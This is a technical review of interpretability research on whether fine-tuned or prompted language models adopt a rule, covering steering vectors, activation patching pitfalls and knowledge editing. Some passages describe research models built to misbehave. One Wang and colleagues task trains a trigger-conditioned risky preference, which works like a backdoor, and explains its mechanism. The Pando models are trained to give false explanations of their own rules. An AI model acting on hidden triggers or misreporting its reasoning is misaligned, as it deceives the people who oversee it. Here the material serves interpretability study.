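The extra output $BAx$ depends on the input $x$, and in these experiments it could vary along 64 directions. Wang and colleagues compared the extra outputs at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all the outputs lay along a single line.

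The single direction that LoRA learned accounts for only part of its success on functions. When the researchers extracted this direction and added it to the original model as a steering vector, the model showed out-of-context reasoning about $3x + 2$, but less reliably than it had with LoRA. Steering vectors that they trained directly did as well as LoRA or better, both on functions and on two other tasks: identifying cities from their distances to other cities, and describing a taste for risk that the model had been trained to have. A fixed vector is therefore enough for these tasks.

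For functions and cities, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename, such as "City 12345", so they supplied the condition "when this name appears" themselves. They suggest that the original model already represents the city or function, and that the vector steers it towards that representation. If so, the model could already compute $3x + 2$, and training taught it what the name refers to. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors for the same function, so a vector that works isn't necessarily *the* representation of what the model learned.

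A fixed vector can also produce conditional behaviour. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only if the prompt contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model chose correctly almost every time on new examples similar to the training ones. They think the vector changes the last token's attention queries to match the trigger's keys, which brings in information favouring risk only when the trigger is present. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the vector stopped working.

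A model can count as having learned a conditional rule even though the vector added by fine-tuning never varies. Causal adoption concerns what the answers depend on, and here they depend on whether the trigger is present. Training linked a trigger the network could already detect to a preference it could already express. A rule whose condition the original model can't compute would be a harder case, since the model would have no existing way to detect the condition that a fixed vector could link to the preference.

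*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to models trained to write insecure code or to play a word game, judging them by their descriptions of their own behaviour. For insecure code, LoRA scored 85%, a vector extracted from it 76% and a directly trained vector 87%. But the LoRA matrices had rank one, so they could only add multiples of a single vector. The result shows that the size of the addition need not vary much between tokens. It can't show that training would settle on one direction if more were available. Wang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that.

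Narrow training data may also partly explain the constant vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models, including some trained on synthetic documents. Their activations had shifted in a recognisable direction even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, though some models then learned the intended content less well. So a rule taught among varied material might not take the form of a constant vector.

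### How trained facts reach their consequences

A rule is more useful if the model can combine it with other knowledge. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*, studied a simple version of this with single facts. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked the model what language people speak in John Doe's city. In their account, informative components store the fact in their changed weights, upstream components turn the question into activations that retrieve it, and downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". They call the upstream and downstream components extractive structures.

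To check where the fact was stored, they restored the original weights in some layers and measured how many wrong languages the model ranked above the right one, on average. After fine-tuning, the average was 0. Restoring the first two thirds of the layers raised it to 8.4, close to the original model's 9.25, while restoring the last third left it at 0.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with the first two thirds of the layers frozen from the start. The model stored the facts in the later layers and recalled them perfectly, but it ranked 6.5 wrong languages above the right one. The facts were probably stored too late in the network for the components that map a city to its language to use them.

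Feng and colleagues suspected that a model builds these routes when it encounters a consequence of a fact it already knows. To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and gave each of 20 cities a random animal. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" is true and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger" is also true. They trained the model on 80 "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences, then on "dax" facts about 20 new people.

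The model could infer the new people's animals if the original facts had come before their consequences in training or been mixed in with them. It couldn't if all the consequences had come first, even though it had learned every training item. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that when the model has already stored a fact, training on the consequence can strengthen a route that starts from that fact. Otherwise, the model can only memorise the consequence.

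The researchers also transplanted such a route between models. They took the weight changes from training one model on consequences of facts it had already learned, and added them to a model that had learned different "dax" facts. On consequences of the second model's own facts, the average number of wrong animals ranked above the right one fell from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from training on the consequences alone lowered it only to 8.38. The successful transplant also carried over some of the first model's memorised answers, so it didn't transfer only the rule.

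What the model knew before fine-tuning also matters. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent a random animal, trained models on pairs such as Paris and "crab", and tested them on other places, such as Munich. They did the same with 70 relations in eleven models. Every model learned its training pairs perfectly, but performance on new items varied widely between relations. The best predictor of this performance was how well a linear probe could read the original relation, such as place to continent, from the model before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model, and the model's ability to recall the original answers was a weaker predictor. These are correlations without interventions, but they show that a perfect score on the training items is little evidence of how well a model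 will handle new ones.

### Different standards for adoption

These studies imply different criteria for when a model has adopted a rule. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the zarn rule ("red" for multiples of 3, "blue" otherwise). Kallini and colleagues' test would patch in the activation for a different number and check whether the colour changes to match. A model that had memorised a colour for each number would also pass. Wang and colleagues would look for a vector that makes the original model answer like the fine-tuned one. Finding one would show how little training had to change, but not whether the model tests for divisibility by 3.

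Feng and colleagues' approach would be to teach the model that "blick" means 12 and then ask for blick's colour. This tests whether the model can combine the rule with new information, but a model that had only memorised a table that includes 12 could also pass.

The approach of Tsvilodub and colleagues comes closest to testing causal adoption. Here it would involve averaging activations over many multiples of 3 and injecting the average when the question is about 10. As with the zarn patches, the edit has to come before the model has chosen the colour. If the model uses the rule, it should answer "red". If it looks up a separate colour for each number, the edit should have no consistent effect, because the lookup doesn't depend on divisibility.

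## When is a changed answer misleading?

If a model uses the zarn rule, injecting the average activation for multiples of 3 should change its answer about 10 from "blue" to "red". But the answer can also turn "red" for reasons unrelated to divisibility, or stay "blue" even though the model uses the rule. Researchers have found several causes of both errors, and checks that catch many of them.

### The edit favours one answer word

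A steering vector can raise the score of one word whatever the question is. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case in which steering at first seemed to repair a skill. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the second follows from the first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model almost always answered "entailment" and missed all 4,957 contradictions. It correctly accepted that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, she is married to herself.

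The researchers built a vector from the difference between the model's average activations on its successes and on its failures, and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they added it only for contradiction questions, the model answered them all correctly. However, its earlier successes had all been on entailment questions and nearly all its failures on contradictions, so the vector could easily encode the difference between the two labels and nothing about logic.

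Their check, called Cross-Rule Transfer, applies the vector to questions the model already answers correctly. On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, the vector gave exactly the same accuracy as adding a constant to the label's logit. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and adding the vector during the reasoning alone repaired nothing, while adding it only at the final answer word had the full effect. (The paper's results for weaker versions of the vector are inconsistent, so the damage may depend on the strength the researchers chose.)

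A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a vector encodes only a word. A vector that made the model treat the two statements as conflicting would also produce false contradictions. Likewise, an edit that changes "zarn" to "not zarn" should make the model wrong about 9. Swapping the colours in the rule helps show whether an edit changes the condition or only pushes the model towards the word "blue". If zarn numbers are "blue" and others "red", an edit to the condition should change the answer for 9 to "red", whereas a push towards "blue" would leave it at "blue". Using different words altogether is also informative, as it was for the subspace that swapped "dog" and "cat" but not "fox" and "owl".

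### The edit opens a pathway the model doesn't use

A learned subspace can produce exactly the predicted answer through a part of the network that normally has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

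Only the third neuron passes the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could change it but is always zero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5. Patching the third neuron gives the correct output, 5. Patching along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns it into a change in the output, although neither normally contributes to the answer. Searching only for changed answers therefore gives no reason to prefer the third neuron.

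The researchers found the same problem in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and the model must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to". To choose "Mary", the model uses a signal about which name came first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal, and heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little. The researchers trained one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely on average.

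| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect comes from a part of it that can't normally affect the answer, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything computed earlier at that position passes through it. They also recommend checking what role a direction plays beyond its effect on the answer.

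Weight edits can mislead in the same way. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers showed that ROME, a popular method for editing facts, acts much like an intervention on a single MLP direction in layers 20 to 35. The intervention lost almost all of its effect when they removed the part that the next weights map to zero. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. A successful edit to a rule therefore doesn't show that the model stored the old rule in that layer.

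In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks actually spread information across neurons. They also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction can disqualify a good one. In the tiny network, removing it from the third neuron's direction leaves a shorter vector, and patching along that vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8.

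If the experimenter scales the short vector up to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output becomes 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because the output depends on only one combination of the three neurons. We therefore can't tell from this tiny network whether the test is sound.

The reply's other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a signal, so a component that moves the model halfway still matters. In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to return the donor's answer. Both groups agree that the residual stream holds a real representation of the name order, and their learned directions there changed 70%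 to 75% of answers.

### A flexible mapping fits any algorithm

A learned subspace consists of straight directions, but a model may store some information in a more complicated form. Researchers could look for that information by training a neural network to translate activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that, for every possible answer, some activation makes the later layers produce it.

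Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can identify both prompts from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer and select an activation that produces that answer. The mapping then does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the model. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

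Allowing only straight directions avoids the problem, but it also excludes any representation with a different shape. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. An experimenter can at least run the same search on a model that can't be using the rule, such as the original model if the rule was fine-tuned in, or the same model without the rule if it was given in the prompt. If the search does equally well there, its success on the taught model isn't evidence that the model adopted the rule. The complexity of the mapping may also be informative. As training of the Pythia models progressed, Sutter and colleagues could get a perfect score with simpler and simpler mappings.

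### The edit creates unnatural activations

Combining parts of two natural activations can create one that the model would never produce itself. Suppose that, for some kind of prompt, the values of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The base activation is (0, 1) and the donor activation is (1, 0). Copying the first neuron's value from the donor gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

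*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching single neurons will eventually produce activations outside the natural distribution, for almost any shape of that distribution. The paper also examines three methods that researchers use on language models: adding average differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features) and swapping learned subspaces. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

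Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by weights $W$, and the shift $v$ lies in a direction those weights ignore, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the layer's output is the same as before. Other shifts can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the tiny copying network, and so produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. They can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. An unnatural activation may be acceptable in a test of whether researchers can control the model, for example, but not in a test of how it normally computes.

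As a partial remedy, when searching for subspaces they add a penalty that keeps the patched activations close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange accuracy, and a version of it made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. They call it a first step, and they don't show that unnatural activations led to wrong conclusions in the published experiments they examined.

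### A component matters but doesn't carry the operation

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) distinguishes four tests of an attention head's role:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the model's performance on the task.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read the requested operation from the head's activation.
- **Ablation reversal:** after removal, restoring the head's original activation repairs the damage.
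- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

A head in Qwen2.5-7B involved in adding and subtracting clock times passed the first three tests. Restoring its activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. But a control activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, making the same answer about 3.8 times as probable, so the patch had probably moved general information about the context rather than the operation.

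No head passed all four tests. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task. In a separate experiment, Quirke tried to make Qwen switch between $(a+b) \times c$ and $(a-b) \times c$ by adding a direction from which the operation was easy to read. The model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 trials of each switch. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%.

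Quirke also tested the method on cases where a portable representation was known to exist, to check that it could detect one. In Qwen, a known function vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained three small networks on addition and subtraction. One formed a compact representation of the operation, and adding the corresponding direction overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control.

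Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that portable representations are absent from the real models. The same caution applies to taught rules, because patching "add two" into a prompt that teaches "add one" requires overriding an explicit instruction, and the known function vector failed to do that. An experimenter could first try the patch in a prompt that doesn't say what to do with the numbers.

### The effect reverses during a conversation

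An edit that works right after a prompt may do the opposite some turns later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicted, just before the model answered, whether the correct answer was "yes". In an empty conversation, steering along that probe's direction made the model more likely to answer "yes", as expected.

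The researchers then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the same steering made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After a conversation about whether the model is conscious, steering had roughly its original effect on questions about consciousness. A successful check in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee success in another.

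A related probe, applied after the answer, distinguished true answers from false ones. After both conversations, its readings reversed for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The probe's training data included prompts that told the model to say the opposite of what it represented as true, so the model doing this would not by itself explain the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. They didn't test whether the representations this second probe reads affect the answers.

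When a rule is taught in a prompt, researchers can repeat the intervention at several points in the conversation. If its effect reverses, the model may have stopped using the rule, or it may still be using the rule but representing it differently. Searching again at the later point for the direction that represents the rule can help distinguish these possibilities.

### When a failed edit is misleading

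If an edit doesn't change the answer, the model may still be using the rule, because backup components can hide the loss of one it normally relies on. In GPT-2, for example, some heads take over when others fail. Restoring information in a corrupted prompt, or disabling several candidate components together, can reveal components that are missed when they are removed one at a time.

Information can also be too spread out for a narrow edit. In the task with Mary and John, Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction for each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2, and each scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%. The output of the whole attention layer reached about 48%, and the residual stream after the layer about 70%. Testing one head at a time would have suggested that the layer was not involved in the task.

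Wu and colleagues also tested whether the information was spread over earlier positions in the text. A direction trained on 16 of these positions together scored only 3%, so the information was not spread out in this case. The Bayesian study found the opposite for flight preferences, where edits had their full effect only when they covered many positions and several layers.

A wider edit carries over more information besides the rule, so it is more likely to simply transfer the donor's context or finished answer. A wide edit therefore needs the same controls as a narrow one. When a wide edit still fails, it is more useful to report the largest effect that the data can't rule out, as Quirke does, than to report only that nothing happened.

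### Do interpretability tools help when the rule is known?

Researchers can check their tools on models trained to follow a known rule. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy learned a decision tree that used one to four of ten listed attributes. For example, a copy might say yes only if the price is low and the colour is red. The researchers trained some copies to explain their real rule, some to explain a false one and some to give no explanation.

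Another language model then saw ten decisions by one of these copies and had to predict further decisions. In some cases, it also received the output of one interpretability tool. When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool. When explanations were missing or false, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient estimates how much a slight change in each part of the input would change the answer. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, did not reliably help.

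Zhong and colleagues think the gradient methods helped because they reflect which attributes affect the decision. The other tools mostly reflected which attributes were present and their values. Like a probe, these tools could show that the model had encoded a car's colour without showing whether the colour affected the decision.

A tool may also fail partly because of flaws in the test model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged them. The models were worse at general conversation than the original Gemma, and their written reasoning on maths problems was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Retraining them on the same rules with pairs of better and worse answers reduced the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general abilities.

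In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations don't prove that the damage made the tool fail, but they are a reason to check that a model can still hold a normal conversation before using it to judge a tool. Wang and colleagues also recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones, which restores some of the lost abilities.

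Behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model provides a different kind of test. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It presents CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts and edits the prompt to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma made a coding error because a function's parameter names were misleading. The researchers measured the result of each edit, so they could ask another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour.

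Some of these predictors could use a tool that reads activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe activations in words. None did better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually referred to both the behaviour and the relevant feature of the prompt, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The predictor had to guess that link from clues that were usually in the transcript too.

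So far, interpretability tools have beaten simple baselines only modestly, and mainly when used to estimate what affects the answer. Both evaluations measure how well a tool helps someone predict behaviour, not whether patching can establish that a model uses a particular rule. Karvonen and colleagues recommend changing prompts or activations to check causal claims based on reading activations.

### Which claims an intervention can support

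In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims in interpretability research go beyond their evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, and apply it to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Kind of question | Example | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
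|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations go with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal in the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular request? | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change would work for other requests |

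Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. That may seem too pessimistic for a neural network, because an experimenter can run a model again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The model's new output answers the counterfactual question for that exact change.

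It is harder to say what the change meant. Joshi and colleagues use the term identifiability for whether the evidence rules out other explanations or leaves several that fit equally well. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, no analysis of that data can show which of them a direction represents. The zarn test has the same weakness if it uses only 9 and 10, which also differ in parity. Even with better-chosen numbers, the result would apply only to the numbers, wordings and points in the conversation that the experimenter tried, unless there were another reason to expect the model to compute the answer the same way elsewhere.

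## Which follow-up questions show that a change has spread?

An edit that changes the model's answer about 9 from "red" to "blue" may have altered the rule or only that one answer. To find out which, researchers can leave the edit in place and ask other questions that depend on the same rule. If the edit altered the rule, those answers should all match the new rule, and unrelated answers should stay the same.

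### A set of questions for the zarn rule

Suppose the base prompt again defines zarn numbers as multiples of 3, with "red" for zarn numbers and "blue" for the rest. It also says that red cards go in the left box and blue cards in the right, and a van collects the left box on Monday and the right box on Friday. A donor prompt is identical except that it defines zarn numbers as multiples of 5. The experimenter patches the donor prompt's activations at the definition into the base prompt, then asks these questions.

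| Type | Question | Before | Predicted after | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | What colour is 9? | red | blue | The patch missed the rule or came too late |
| Paraphrase | A card shows the number nine. Which colour does the rule give it? | red | blue | The effect depends on the wording |
| Reverse | Which is red, 9 or 10? | 9 | 10 | The patch affects the step from number to colour, but not from colour to number |
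| One step away | Which box does card 9 go in? | left | right | The model chooses the box without using the altered colour |
| Two steps away | On which day does the van collect card 9? | Monday | Friday | The change stops before the last step |
| New case | What colour is 25? | blue | red | The patch changed the answer for 9 but not the rule |
| Control, rules agree | What colour is 30? | red | red | The patch pushes the model towards "blue" |
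| Control, unrelated | Is 9 odd? | yes | yes | The patch damaged other information |

The new case is especially informative because the answer for 25 should change from "blue" to "red" while the answer for 9 should change from "red" to "blue", and a general push towards one colour can't produce both changes.

The predictions depend on what the edit is meant to alter. If the experimenter changes only the representation of whether 9 is zarn, the model's answers about the colour, box and day for 9 should change, but it should still answer that 25 is blue. Experimenters should write down their predictions before running the test, because otherwise they could explain almost any mixture of answers afterwards.

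A wrong answer is evidence about the patch only if the model can otherwise answer that kind of question. To check this, the experimenter can ask every question twice more without a patch, once after the base prompt and once after the donor prompt. If the model says "Monday" for card 9 even when the prompt defines zarn numbers as multiples of 5, the same answer after the patch doesn't show that the change failed to spread.

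### One branch for each question

If the experimenter asks all the questions in one conversation, the model reads its earlier answers before giving each new one. Once it has written that 9 is blue, it can work out the box from the word "blue" without using the altered rule. It may also stick to an earlier answer. In their work on implanted claims, Slocum and colleagues found that a model that took a position early in its written reasoning rarely reversed it later.

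The experimenter can ask each question in a separate branch so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. This means running the patched prompt up to a point before any question, saving the model's state, and starting every question from an identical copy of it. The experimenter can also write "9 is blue" into the conversation of an unedited model and ask about the box. If that model outputs "right", then the same output from an edited model that has already described 9 as blue is no evidence that the edit spread.

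Software for running language models usually stores the keys and values that attention heads compute at each position, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Patching the residual stream at one position after layer 10 changes the keys and values that layers 11 and above compute there, but not those from layers 1 to 10. If the experimenter then adds a follow-up question and reuses the stored keys and values, heads in the later layers read the altered ones, while heads in the earlier layers still read the originals.

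If the software instead processes the whole conversation again from the text, the patch disappears unless the experimenter reapplies it. The text still contains the definition "multiples of 3", along with any answer the model gave under the patch. If the model then returns to "red", this doesn't show that the patch had a shallow effect, because the patch is gone. If the model keeps answering "blue", it may only be repeating its earlier answer.

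Changes to the weights avoid this problem because they apply every time the model runs. A steering vector avoids it only if the experimenter adds the vector while the model answers, as well as while it reads the prompt. But the vector then acts directly on every answer, so agreement between answers is weaker evidence that the model carried the change from one step to the next.

### Swapping the middle step of a two-step question

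With a two-step question, an experimenter can alter the intermediate result and predict a new final answer. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, using 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The model has to work out that the object is a black hole and then answer "event horizon". They paired each prompt with another about the same property of a different concept.

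To get a vector for a concept, the researchers put its name in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. They averaged the activations at selected positions in the sentence about Paris, after subtracting the typical activation at each position. This prompt contains neither the original question nor its answer, so the vector can't just be a copy of the partner prompt's answer. They then removed the original concept from the activations for the question and added the partner's concept. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

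| Change | Partner's answer in the top ten | Original answer still in the top ten | Partner's answer in, original out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the original concept | 45.5% | 17.2% | 38.2% |
| Only add the partner's concept | 39.6% | 38.7% | 22.2% |
| Only remove the original concept | 4.0% | 33.1% | 1.7% |
| Add a random direction | 3.6% | 89.6% | 1.6% |

Removing the original concept usually pushed its answer out of the top ten but rarely brought in the partner concept's answer, so damage alone doesn't explain the swap. Full replacement pushed out the original answer and brought in the partner's in 59.0% of trials with Llama-3.3-70B, but in only 15.7% with Qwen3.6-27B.

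These figures count answers among the model's ten leading candidates, so they overstate how often the model would give the new answer. The vector for "black hole" might also make "event horizon" more likely only because the two often occur together. Asking several questions after the same swap would help rule this out. An association would make the same words more likely each time, whereas a model using the new concept should give a different answer to each question. Most concepts appeared in only one prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence of this kind.

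### Measuring spread and side effects together

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested both what should change and what should stay the same. They used hierarchies such as city, country, region and continent. For each country, they found a direction that represents belonging to it. To move Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, they changed the activation at the end of the city's name, in every layer:

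$$h' = h + \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{\text{Morocco}} - v_{\text{Israel}})$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\lVert h\rVert$ scales it to the size of the activation. The researchers then asked separately about the city's country, region and continent. For Tiberias, all three answers changed as they should, to Morocco, Northern Africa and Africa. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should change its country but not its region or continent. The table gives the results for places in Llama 3.1 8B.

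| What differs between the old and new country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 42% changed | 85% stayed | 85% stayed |
| Country and region | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% stayed |
| Country, region and continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

An answer counts as changed if the new label scores above the old one, even if a third label scores higher still. An answer that should stay the same has to remain the top choice.

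In the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country. If the edit had changed the country first, then the region, then the continent, changes should have become rarer at each step. More likely, the directions for Morocco and Israel contain information about the region or continent, so the edit changes those answers directly. Sakata and colleagues also say that their results don't show step-by-step propagation.

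To measure side effects, they applied each edit to something it should not affect. For example, they would take an edit meant to move a place from Israel to Morocco and apply it to a place that the model had correctly located in a third country. The side effect is the share of these correct answers that become wrong. The next table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over five kinds of hierarchy, including organisms and organisations.

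| Source of the directions | Intended change | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' method | 56% | 21% |
| A linear classifier | 35% | 19% |
| Average activations | 16% | 6% |

The average-activation method has the fewest side effects, but it also has the least effect overall, so a good score on control questions means little unless the edit also makes the intended changes. The control questions test whether the edit changes other items of the same kind. Researchers also need to ask unrelated questions about the edited item itself, such as whether 9 is odd.

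### Why edited facts often fail to spread

Research on editing weights supplied many of these follow-up questions. ROME, the editing method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats a weight matrix in one MLP layer as a store that returns a value for each key. The key represents the subject of a fact, such as the Space Needle. ROME adds a rank-one change to the matrix $W$:

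$$W' = W + u\,c^\top, \qquad W'k = Wk + (c \cdot k)\,u$$

It chooses $u$ and $c$ so that the subject's key returns the new value. For a key $k$ unrelated to $c$, $c \cdot k$ is close to zero, so the output hardly changes. This protects other facts, but it also limits how far an edit can spread. A question that starts from Seattle produces a different key from one that starts from the Space Needle. The paper reports that changing the association in both directions takes two edits.

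Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits that tests for such consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then answer that Prince is Nicholas's sibling, and include Nicholas's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings. It should also name Nicholas as a brother when a question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Its answers should still give Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister, and his mother should not change.

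Three editing methods did poorly on most of these tests across five models. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, though it still left many errors. Larger models handled the consequences better.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on questions that combine several facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. They selected chains of facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall one at a time. Before any editing, it correctly answered only 40.5% of the questions that combined them. After ROME edited up to four facts in a chain, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of these questions.

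Even against the fair baseline of 40.5% rather than 100%, the edits failed badly. The scoring was also generous, since the model needed to answer only one of three versions of each question correctly. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers, did better on the edited facts (96.2%) but no better on the combined questions (7.0%).

A wrong answer to a two-step question doesn't show which step failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step question separately. It also separates questions that need the edited fact in the first step from those that need it in the second. The order matters because a fact needed in the first step must be available early enough for later layers to use it. Feng and colleagues found the same constraint for fine-tuned facts, where storing a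 city too late in the network prevented the model from working out the language spoken there.

### Editing the different forms of a rule

A rule applies to an unlimited number of new cases, and a model may learn it as a formula, a description or a set of examples. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested all three forms with 200 rules from mathematics and physics. One edit changed the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The description became "the square root of the sum of the numbers", and the example gave 5 for 16 and 9 instead of 12.

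To find which layers matter for each form of a rule, researchers added noise to the name of the rule's subject in the prompt, restored the original activation in one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the target answer recovered. In GPT-J, recovery peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for numerical examples. The order was the same in Llama-3-8B, with peaks in layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. These separate peaks don't prove that the model stores the rule twice, because numerical examples also require arithmetic, which may explain why later layers matter more for them. Noise can also exaggerate the importance of some layers, as Zhang and Nanda found.

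The researchers' editing method makes one change to the early layers for both formulas and descriptions, and another to the middle layers for examples. The table compares this method with simpler ones in Qwen2-7B.

| Method | Applies the rule to numbers | Consistent across the three forms |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| All three forms, in the same layers | 50.6% | 82.5% |
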